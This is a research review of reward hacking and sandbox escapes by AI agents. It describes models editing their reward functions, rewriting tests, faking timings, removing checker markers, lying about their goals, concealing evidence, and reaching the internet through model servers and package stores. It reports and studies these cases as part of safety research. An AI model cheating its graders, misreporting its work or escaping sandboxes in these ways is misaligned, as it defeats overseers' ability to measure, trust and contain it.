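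Further training that rewarded the model for helpful, honest and harmless answers, as judged by a learned scorer, did not significantly change how often it tampered. Training away the flattery made tampering much less common, but the model still tampered more often than the control.

Readers of the transcripts found that the 45 edits differed in motive and in whether the model hid them. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, one reader reported that the model typically treated the constant reward of −10 as a fault that would stop an agent from learning and tried to repair it, often telling the user. Another reader, who was working with the team on a separate project, classified 25 of the 48 transcripts in which the reward had risen to some other non-zero value. This reader judged 14 to be badly motivated, but only 6 to be both clearly badly motivated and hidden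 from the user. In one transcript, the model set the reward to 15, wrote several lines of nonsense words because every action now scored the same, and then went back to the question.

The researchers replied that a model asked for a count should not edit the reward, whatever its reasons. But they agreed that they had cut too much discussion of motives from the paper, and they restored some of it. They also published the seven transcripts in which the model got past the check, and noted that several showed a confused but honest attempt at the task.

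An edit meant as a well-intentioned repair still counts as reward tampering. Even if only half of the edits count, that leaves more than 20, compared with none for the control. Another commenter argued that a factor of two hardly matters because training reinforces successful tampering. On this view, any rate above roughly one in a million is a concern in a long training run. The cleaning robot's accident started at a rate of one in 1,000, slightly below the rate in this test. The same commenter concluded little from the study, though, because developers were unlikely to let a model reach its real reward mechanism.

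### Three flaws in real training environments

Developers let models get close to the tests that score the models' programs. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, with the AI safety group Redwood Research, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding environments that Anthropic used in its own work, and they chose environments where a model could cheat.

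Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models and the same three flaws. The first let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The second let the program exit with a success code before any test ran. Both are forms of input tampering. The third let the model write a file that the testing software loads automatically and that can change how the tests behave, which exposed the scoring code itself. The coding benchmark SWE-bench has had a flaw of this third kind. All three existed because the tests shared a process or a folder with the code they tested.

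The researchers made sure that the model knew about the flaws. In one version of the experiment, they described the flaws in the prompt. In the other, they used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles and papers so that it learns their contents.

As expected, the model learned to exploit the flaws, but at the same point in training its behaviour also got worse in other ways. According to the paper's abstract and the researchers' summary, both quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, it cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with its training. When the researchers had it work on the code for this study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes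 a transcript in which a user asked the model about its goals. In its private reasoning, the model wrote that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, and it then composed a lie about wanting to help people.

Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow fault produces broad ones that nobody trained for. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) suggests that the link comes from the text a model first learns from, which presumably associates cheating on tests with a generally bad character. Training that strengthens the cheating would then strengthen the rest of that character too.

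### Which countermeasures worked

When the flaws were closed so that a model could not cheat, it did not pick up the other behaviour. Closing them part of the time helped in proportion. Mowshowitz reports that when cheating failed in half of the cases, the wider effect was roughly half as large. Removing the examples of cheating from the training data afterwards did not help.

After ordinary safety training, in which people's judgements of chat answers supply the reward, the model behaved well in conversations that resembled the training prompts but badly when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem. Safety training on a wider range of prompts worked better.

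One counterintuitive remedy was *inoculation prompting*. During training, the researchers added a line to the prompt that presented cheating on the tests as acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of its wider misbehaviour disappeared. Prompts that strictly forbade cheating made that misbehaviour worse, according to The Decoder. Both results fit the explanation from character, because cheating marks a model as bad when it breaks an explicit ban but not when it is permitted. Anthropic uses the method in Claude's training as a backstop for flaws it has failed to find.

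Inoculation, in which the prompt requests or permits cheating, leaves the route open, so cheating still produces a false score. In an earlier experiment, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a model trained on examples of test cheating did not pick up the habit when the prompts in those examples asked for cheating. Inoculation is harder in reinforcement learning because cheating keeps earning reward. Oliver Habryka, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, objected that permission to cheat makes sense in a game-like exercise, but that nobody can tell a model to feel free to cheat on a crucial task.

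Attempts to repeat the results have partly succeeded. Jose and Stastny at Redwood trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution could not pass. The prompts included hints about the flaws. Models that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training, and their scores on tests of misbehaviour rose. Inoculation prompts kept these scores close to those of models that had never cheated.

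They also tried giving the permission in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents before the coding training. The documents described reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. A model's stated view of a flaw evidently doesn't reliably predict how exploiting that flaw will change its behaviour.

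Golechha and colleagues got less consistent results. Their models learned to cheat reliably, but the wider misbehaviour varied a good deal with the model and the test. In one test, a model assists at a trading firm and learns that its programme will expand if one more human manager is found to have broken the rules. Two copies of the small model Olmo 7B, trained from different random starting points, fabricated such a violation in 65 and 39 percent of trials. On the three other tests listed beside it, neither copy exceeded 10 percent. Inoculation did not clearly help. On two of the tests, models trained with permission to cheat misbehaved most, though this may be noise because there was only one training run per prompt.

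### Were the flaws too easy to see?

In both Anthropic studies, critics could reasonably say that the researchers had pointed the model to the flaw. The 2024 test was the cruder of the two, and a commenter compared it to an empty room with a hole in the floor and a sign warning people not to step in. The commenter added that the program labelled as the reward function could not have been the one that trained the model, because it ignored its input. One of the researchers called the comparison fair and explained that they had chosen a constant reward because the Claude 2 models of the time could not reason about much more. The paper claimed only that a model can in principle go from flattery to tampering, and acknowledged that the curriculum exaggerated the incentives to cheat.

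The 2025 study partly addressed this by using real environments and a real reward, but it still told the model where the flaws were. Golechha and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's ordinary training text, and may already have. This seems right, since the published studies describe the flaws.

Models can also find flaws without much help. In the experiment in *Steering RL training*, the prompt named the function that would run the tests but didn't say that the model could overwrite it. The post argues that this setup resembles the mistakes researchers make when they build training environments. Wu and Tang's models also learned to rewrite their tests without instructions.

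It is much less certain whether the wider misbehaviour follows when nobody has described the flaws. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of flawed coding tasks and left them to discover the flaws. Both models found flaws and also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks. GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success, which defeated tests that the researchers had expected would take real ingenuity to beat. Yet training made essentially no difference on the six tests of misbehaviour from the 2025 study. Strict warnings against cheating also made no difference, in contrast to Anthropic's result.

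Yudelson and Ivanov think the choice of model matters, and that the synthetic documents may have taught Anthropic's model to treat reward hacking as a single trait associated with malice. They also say their own training may have been too short or too limited to software tasks. A commenter added that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished, so it probably appears less readily than published results suggest.

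Anthropic's fullest answer came later. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, took a model of the size of Claude Opus and trained it at scale on 80 production environments that they knew to be open to cheating. They regard it as a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had not worked to prevent reward hacking. (MacDiarmid and Wright had worked on the 2025 study too.)

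The resulting model would tamper with its own reward function. In simulations it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. But where there was no clear grader, the trained model appeared aligned, and the researchers found no sign that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself.

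The new model did serious harm, but in pursuit of a score. The 2025 model, by contrast, turned malicious in settings that had nothing to do with scores, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models hardly changed beyond their cheating. The new model's behavior is close to what the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes, in which a shortcut learned on one task grows into a general habit of pursuing whatever an evaluator can be made to reward. There is now fairly strong evidence that cheating spreads to other scored tasks, but the evidence that it makes a model generally malicious depends heavily on the model and on how it learned about the flaws.

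### When the model grades itself

Some training methods deliberately let a model influence its own score. For example, the model may criticise its own answers, and developers then use the criticism as training data. If the model's verdict sets the reward, the model can tamper with that reward without finding a bug. Africa and Ting describe when tampering beats honest work.

In their argument, work on the task can change what the scorer observes only by changing the state of the world, such as by producing a better summary. They then assume three things:

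- Some action $a_w$ changes the observation directly and always earns an expected reward of 1, the maximum.
- Work on the task earns at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step on average, which is less than 1.
- The action $a_w$ is available in every state, so nothing the agent does can close the route.

Let $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, be the weight the agent gives each step's reward relative to the step before. An agent that chooses $a_w$ forever collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any behaviour can collect. An agent that works on the task once and then acts to maximise its reward collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The first total is larger by at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, the advantage mentioned earlier. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}} = 0.8$, the totals are 10 and 9.8.

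In self-grading, the model outputs an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward. Inflating the grade is input tampering, because the model supplies the number the scorer reads.

The proof is sound, but it concerns only the best possible behaviour, which training may never produce. The second assumption fails for a model that always answers correctly, since an honest grade of 1 cannot be improved. A model that grades itself also does not have to choose between working and cheating, because it gets the same reward for a good answer graded 1 as for nonsense graded 1. The argument therefore predicts inflated grades, but not that the model will neglect the task.

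Africa and Ting tested the prediction on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In the control condition, an outside scorer set the reward and the model did not grade itself. In the "honest" condition, the model graded itself but the outside scorer still set the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompt, so a difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

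When a model's grade for its own work was its reward, the grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on summaries and about 0.20 on film reviews. Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks make a guaranteed reward more attractive. But part of the difference may be arithmetic. The gap can't be larger than 1 minus the accuracy, so a model that gets most reviews right has little room to inflate its grade.

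When the models' grades for their own work no longer affected their reward, the gap on summaries fell to about 0.55. On the other two tasks, the gap was near zero or negative, which means the models sometimes graded themselves too low. The link to reward therefore accounts for less than half of the inflation on summaries, and Africa and Ting attribute the rest to overconfidence that didn't depend on the reward. That overconfidence may be overstated, because the outside scorer measured how many words a summary shared with a reference text, so a good summary in different words would score low.

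Mistral kept getting most of its arithmetic right while it inflated its grades, perhaps because it could already do the arithmetic and training gave it no reason to stop. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but that explanation is less likely because correct answers earned nothing extra when the grade was the reward.

The models were small and had a very simple way to cheat. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, if it recognised that people use those grades to decide whether to trust or deploy it. Their experiment could not test this.

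### What an open route costs

An exposed scorer can waste a training run, and the model may also go on to cheat, or do something worse, in tasks that don't have the flaw. Repairing the scorer afterwards would not undo that behavior.

This makes it important to find flaws before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes using a "hack agent" to attack the prepared coding environments. The developers use its findings to tighten access, and the agent tries again until it can no longer find an exploit in any of them. The agent may still miss flaws, and the model in training may become better at finding them, so Xiaomi also audits the environments throughout training.

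Qi and colleagues recommend much the same, with inoculation prompts as a fallback for whatever those measures miss. Their model also shows why a designer who discovers an open route late should not rely on ordinary conversations to check for damage. The designer has to test the model on new tasks with a visible grader and an opportunity to cheat.

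## Coding agents that alter the tests, the clock or the log

In the Anthropic studies, the researchers knew about the flaws and often told the model where they were. Four reports from 2025 describe agents that raised their scores in systems that nobody had designed to encourage this. In each case, the agent's code and the scorer shared a running process, the number a process returns when it ends, a block of memory or a log.

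### The clock and the answer in METR's tasks

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI agents on software engineering and AI research tasks. Its June 2025 report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, describes runs in which the agent tried to manipulate the scorer. In one task, the agent had to write a faster version of a short program that runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The scorer computed the correct answer with a slow reference program, ran the agent's program in the same process, compared the two outputs and recorded how long the agent's program took.

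OpenAI's model o3 wrote a program that searched the running process for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the call that makes the clock wait for the GPU to finish, so the recorded time was too short.

Both steps were input tampering. The rule still rewarded a correct output and a short time, but o3 had falsified the evidence for each. It could do this because its code ran in the same Python process as the scorer, and Python lets code inspect or replace almost anything in its own process. If the scorer had run in a separate process and kept its own time, o3 would not have had access to the answer or the clock.

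How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR counted 8 cheating runs out of 1,087 (0.7 percent) on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and 39 out of 128 (30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A single RE-Bench task, which asked the agent to speed up a program for fine-tuning a language model, accounted for 21 of the 39, and o3 cheated in every run of it. Without that task, the RE-Bench rate is 17 percent. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because agents could see the whole scoring function there. That seems plausible, but the sets also differ in other ways, such as how often the goal is to push a number as far as possible instead of to pass a test.

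### Leaving before the tests run

When a program ends, it passes a number called an exit code to whatever started it, and by convention 0 means success. In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that an agent in training had found that its code could end the process with a 0 before all the tests had run, which the scorer counted as a pass. The agent's code and the tests ran in the same process, so either could set the exit code that the scorer relied on. Golechha and colleagues later put the same flaw into their rebuilt environments.

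The agent first exited early in a few environments where an honest solution was very hard or impossible. But the trick worked in every environment and was often easier than solving the problem, so it spread to the rest. The cleaning robot's overwriting spread in much the same way, except that the robot found it by chance, while the impossible tasks gave this agent a reason to look for something else. Removing unsolvable tasks from a training set may therefore delay the discovery of a flaw, but it won't fix the flaw.

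The fix is much the same as for GenProg's missing answer file. The scorer should treat a missing test result as a failure, and the results must come from a process that the agent's code cannot write to.

### Kernels that computed nothing

A *kernel* is a small program that runs on a GPU, and faster kernels make language models cheaper to train and run. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented a system in which language models write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and repeatedly improve the fastest ones. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) claimed a median speedup of 1.34 times across 250 tasks, and up to 381 times for one operation.

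Outsiders soon found they could not reproduce the speedups. Jack Clark's newsletter, Import AI (2025), reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found one cause, a memory exploit that let the system avoid the correctness check. Sakana admitted this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), and added that the system had found other exploits in the tasks. A single false kernel can produce a record speedup, although a few would hardly change the median.

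The tasks came from KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update by the benchmark's own developers, describes how a kernel could pass without computing anything:

1. The scorer runs the reference program, which leaves the right answer in a block of GPU memory.
2. The program gives the block back when it no longer needs it, but nothing erases the contents.
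3. The scorer runs the agent's kernel, which asks for memory to hold its output and receives the same block.
4. The kernel writes nothing, and the scorer finds the right answer in the block.

The kernel also looks extremely fast, since doing nothing takes almost no time. Although the kernel altered nothing, this case fits input tampering better than gaming, because the rule was sound and the scorer graded its own answer as the kernel's. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) closed the route by running the agent's kernel first, when there was no right answer in memory.

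Baronio and colleagues were training a model on these tasks, and their reward formula makes clear what was at stake. A correct kernel earned

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{baseline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}},$$

where the fraction is the speedup over standard software, and an incorrect one earned nothing. Correctness is worth 0.3 and speed has no upper limit. An honest kernel that is 1.1 times as fast as the baseline, which was the average for the trained model's best attempts, earns 1.4. An empty kernel that appears to be 100 times as fast earns 100.3, or as much as about 70 honest ones. When they trained a smaller model this way, it cheated and failed to learn the task. They started the final run from a stronger model and added strict checks.

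Some false speedups came from the design of the task rather than a flaw in memory. A few KernelBench tasks had the same correct result for every input, such as the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns $n$ numbers into $n$ positive fractions that sum to 1. The mean is always $1/n$, so a kernel can return $1/n$ without using the input values. This could be considered gaming or a legitimate optimization. METR's quality filters removed 43 tasks for this and related reasons.

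*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of their earlier study, reports an average speedup of 3.13 times for their method on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding the tasks with loopholes reduced the average to 1.49 times. Individual kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. The remaining gain is still useful, so the system did learn to write faster kernels as well as to produce false speedups.

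The Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends checking recorded times against the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about $2 \times 4{,}096^3$, or 137 billion, arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision they consider, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, and the larger of the two bounds applies. A shorter recorded time shows that something is wrong, even if it's unclear how the agent produced it. The check misses smaller distortions, such as a kernel that needs 0.4 milliseconds but appears to take 0.2.

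Developers have kept finding new versions of the problem. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents that moved work onto a parallel queue that the timer did not measure, and others that exploited a timing loop's repetition of the same calculation. One of its countermeasures records the memory addresses of certain critical functions before the agent's code runs and checks afterwards that they haven't changed. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the reported speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000 times because a kernel could store its output in the first round and return the stored copy in every later round.

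### An agent that removed its checker's markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own source code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with one agent and had it propose and make a change to itself. They tested each new version on coding problems and archived the ones that worked, so that later versions could branch from them. The agent's language model stayed the same. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 percent.

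The tampering happened in a side experiment. When its input grew very long, the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote what looked like the record of a tool run, complete with passing tests, without running anything. The researchers set the agent to fix this. To measure progress, they had the agent's code put special markers in its log whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating the log. Each version of the agent earned up to 1 point for a log without imitations and, once it achieved that, up to 1 more if every call to the model involved a tool. The score was the average over three tasks.

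In 150 rounds, one version reached a score of 1.67 by honest means, such as removing claims about tool use when no tool had run. Another reached the maximum of 2 after only two changes. It had replaced the markers with a different way of recording tool use, despite instructions not to change them. The checker found no markers and wrongly reported that the problem was gone.

The agent and the checker shared the log, and the agent could edit the code that wrote it because that code was part of the agent. The researchers had hidden the checker's own code, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they left it visible. But hiding the checker's code did not protect the log it read. Eurisko's H59 had used the same kind of flaw.

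Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox with strict time limits. This protected the host computer but not the score, because the log was inside the sandbox with the agent. In discussing safety, they mention that part of the system could be made impossible for the agent to modify. Lenat built something similar for Eurisko about forty years earlier. To protect the log, it would be enough for the program that runs the tools to record each use, instead of the agent's code. The archive kept every version's changes, so the researchers could see afterwards which edit had raised the score. They give only one example, so there is no rate to compare with METR's.

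### Whether asking is enough

The simplest response to all this is to tell the agent not to cheat, and METR tried it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results from METR's 2025 report:

| What the prompt added | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
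| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work would help research on Alzheimer's disease, and a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of 5 percent, as they would be with 20 runs per prompt. If so, the drop from 80 to 70 percent is two runs, and even the gap between the best and worst prompts is five runs, which could be chance. No wording came close to stopping the behaviour on this task, but the table can't show that one wording works better than another or that asking for the intended method backfires.

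The Darwin Gödel Machine's edit is a second case of an agent breaking an explicit instruction, and Rogero notes that some models do so even while referring to the instruction in their written reasoning. Developers still rely on instructions. After the false speedups of over 1,000 times, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* added rules against cheating to every agent's first prompt, and it describes them as necessary for honest measurements. People also enforced the correctness constraints in that project, so it's hard to know how much cheating the rules prevented by themselves.

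*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that *character training*, which teaches a model to follow a set of rules or values, did not prevent the small model GPT-OSS-20b from learning to cheat. After the character training, the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on flawed coding environments taken from Yudelson and Ivanov's study. They measured cheating on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the written task, so a model that passes them must have cheated or written special cases for the tests. The result concerns one small model, but it agrees with Anthropic's finding that training on helpful, honest answers left the rate of reward editing about the same.

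Instructions can help a good deal, as naming the real goal did in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race. But most of METR's agents cheated even though they had a clear task and a plain request, so a designer who needs a reliable score cannot rely on instructions alone.

### Measuring a model that cheats

By the middle of 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil a measurement. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on them, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depended on how METR scored those runs:

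| How METR counts runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Each depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would have solved none of those tasks, which is probably too harsh, while counting them as successes assumes that it would have solved them all. Leaving them out may also skew the estimate, because a model may cheat mostly where honest work is hard, so that the easier tasks remain. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so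 wide.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. From the long-term trend and from other scores that OpenAI supplied, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, which argues against taking 270 hours at face value. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.)

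In one of METR's two examples, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, which the scorer ran, and used them to learn about the hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model read what it was not supposed to read and then gave the scorer a correct answer. Nothing in METR's description suggests that it also changed a test or a clock. Isolation therefore has to prevent reading as well as writing, because a leaked answer makes a test worthless even if the test itself is unchanged.

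Much of what developers reported in 2026 involves coding agents. Designers often build coding tasks from real bugs in public software. They copy the project, reset it to just before the bug was fixed, and ask the agent to fix it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that the copy usually includes the project's full history, which may still contain the real fix. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models in training looked up fixes in the history or copied the finished function from another folder. The developers removed the history and the spare copies. They also isolated and restored the protected test files so that an agent's changes to them could not affect the final score.

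Such behaviour can be very common. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, had a second model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. According to Rogero, the reviewer judged that in 63 percent of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode task set, often by trying to steal the grading material from the testing software.

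The research group Transluce studied ordinary use by examining recorded coding sessions between people and agents. It looked for agents that lied about their success or weakened the processes meant to check them. It found both often, but rated the behaviour as severe in slightly under 2 percent of sessions. This figure cannot be combined with Cursor's and METR's into a general rate of tampering. Cursor reported a share of successes and METR a share of attempts, both mainly involving stolen answers, while Transluce counted sessions that may not have included a test.

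It is also unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero finds that they seem to in Cursor's data, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and on ImpossibleBench, except for the Claude models. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, because models that behave well on a standard task may cheat on a harder version. There is less dispute about how sophisticated the cheating is. For example, when the developers of the Chinese model family Qwen blocked certain ways of reaching GitHub, the website that hosts most public code, their agents tried to reach it with other commands.

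### A wish for reward or a literal reading

An agent that tampers with a test may be pursuing the reward itself, or it may have taken the task literally. If the instruction is to get the lowest possible time, altering the clock to show a low time does, in a sense, follow it. The difference matters in practice because a clearer prompt should correct a misunderstanding but would do little to stop an agent that is pursuing the reward.

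Some of the evidence supports the innocent reading, that the agent did not mean to cheat. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comments on its edit describe a switch from text markers to a "structured format", a routine kind of tidying in programming. The agent could not see the checker, so it had no direct way to tell that the change would stop it from working. It may have been careless about an instruction, and the scoring then rewarded the carelessness, much as GenProg's test rewarded a deleted file. Rogero also cites Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which 72 percent of the cheating runs contained an explicit justification in the model's reasoning. Thaman infers that models often see an exploit as a legitimate solution. That may be right, although a model pursuing the reward could also write a justification.

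The innocent reading fits o3 less well. METR wrote in 2025 that models disavowed such strategies when asked and seemed to know that users did not want them. Asking o3 to use the intended methods should have cleared up any misunderstanding, but it didn't reduce how often o3 used these strategies. The reasoning of OpenAI's models in training is also evidence against the innocent reading. One excerpt that Rogero reproduces reads, "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Another ends with "Let's hack", which is weaker evidence than it looks because programmers also use "hack" for any quick and ugly solution.

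A wish for reward doesn't explain all of this behavior either. The models in METR's tests were not in training, so nothing they did there was rewarded. They might have believed they would be rewarded, or they might have made the visible check pass out of habit, without wanting anything, because training had rewarded doing so. Such a habit is enough to explain why the early exit spread at OpenAI.

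*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, tries to separate these explanations. The researchers trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users and developers prefer and about what the grading program rewards, then observed what it did when the two conflicted. According to Rogero's summary, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and did so more as its training progressed. A fixed habit would not obviously change in response to new information about the grader, and a model that took its instructions literally should have done what the user preferred. This is the best evidence so far that at least one model aims at the grade, but it concerns only o3, and the researchers had trained the beliefs into it.

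Concealment is even harder to explain as a literal reading of the user's request, because an agent that thinks it is doing what the user asked has no reason to hide anything. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

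## Sandboxed agents and the services they could reach

The agents that falsified clocks and logs ran alongside the program that scored them. Designers can move the scorer to a separate machine. They can also confine the agent to a *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to keep a program from affecting the computer and network around it. Many sandboxes are *containers*, which share the host computer's operating system but can access only their own files and processes. Others are virtual machines, which have their own operating systems and are usually harder to escape.

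An agent can rarely do useful work in a completely sealed sandbox. A coding agent often has to install other people's software, so designers let it reach a package store, a server that holds copies of that software. A container manager runs outside the containers and starts and stops them. The language model is usually too large to run in the sandbox, so the agent's software has to contact a model server elsewhere. Each of these services can do things the agent is not supposed to do, such as connect to the internet.

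An agent that can send requests to a service may be able to make the service use permissions the agent doesn't have. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. In the classic example, a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, has permission to write to a file of billing records. A user without that permission tells the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the records. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission, and nothing checks whether the user does. An agent's action interface therefore includes anything the services it can reach will do at its request, even if that action isn't on its official list of tools.

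### A container manager and a model server

OpenAI (2024) reported an early case in the system card for its o1 models. In a security test, a model had to break into a target program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. One target failed to start. While looking for the cause, o1-preview found it could give commands to the container manager, which was misconfigured, according to ZME Science. The model first tried to repair the target. When that failed, it had the manager start a new copy that printed the flag.

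This was close to input tampering. The scorer relied on the target to release the flag only to a successful attacker, and the model restarted the target so that it released the flag to anyone. The container manager accepted commands from anything that could reach it, without distinguishing callers by permission, so it was not strictly a confused deputy. Designers can close this route by making the manager unreachable to the agent or by requiring a credential that the agent lacks.

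OpenAI called the behaviour benign and typical of system administration, but also an example of a model gathering more access when its goal proved impossible. OpenAI did not see this kind of cheating on its security tasks when it tested the later o1. The difference could be due to the model or to a repaired test.

The deputy was easier to recognise in Prime Intellect's *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*, published in August 2026. Prime Intellect, which makes tools for training and testing agents, deleted a file containing a code word from a software project, removed the relevant project history and turned off web access. It then asked agents to recover the word, which it believed to be impossible. It tried GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and Kimi K3 with varying amounts of reasoning, and one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro submitted the right word.

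The word was still in a public copy of the project on GitHub. The sandbox blocked GitHub but had to let the agent reach the model server, which accepts web addresses as attachments and fetches the pages itself. The agent asked the server to fetch the pages it needed from GitHub. The request was valid and carried a valid key, so the program that relayed traffic to the server passed it on.

Prime Intellect found no sign that the model had accessed anything except public pages. The prompt had told it to use the capabilities in its environment and to keep investigating, so the run provides little evidence about whether the model would break a rule. It does show that a sandbox described as offline had a route to the web.

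Prime Intellect's repaired software also applies its list of permitted sites to searches and downloads that the model server makes for the agent. Meridian Labs made similar changes to Inspect, another testing framework. Prime Intellect warned that the same feature in several openly available model servers could give an attacker access to a company's internal systems. Some of those servers now refuse to fetch remote files by default. Others offer a list of permitted sites, which protects only operators who turn it on.

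### Warning signs at OpenAI

In a much more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test got out of their sandboxes through a package store and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, the sandboxes had no direct access to the internet. To let agents install software, OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package store. Artifactory could fetch packages from outside, and many agents shared one credential for it.

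The trouble began when OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training needed linked files it couldn't reach to complete a spreadsheet. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, an attack called *server-side request forgery*, which applies the confused deputy problem to web servers. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet.

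On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials and gained administrator access to it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to a security test and noticed the message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI took the store offline and found the extent of the intrusion only after the agents' activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. Less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents reached the internet through it by another route.

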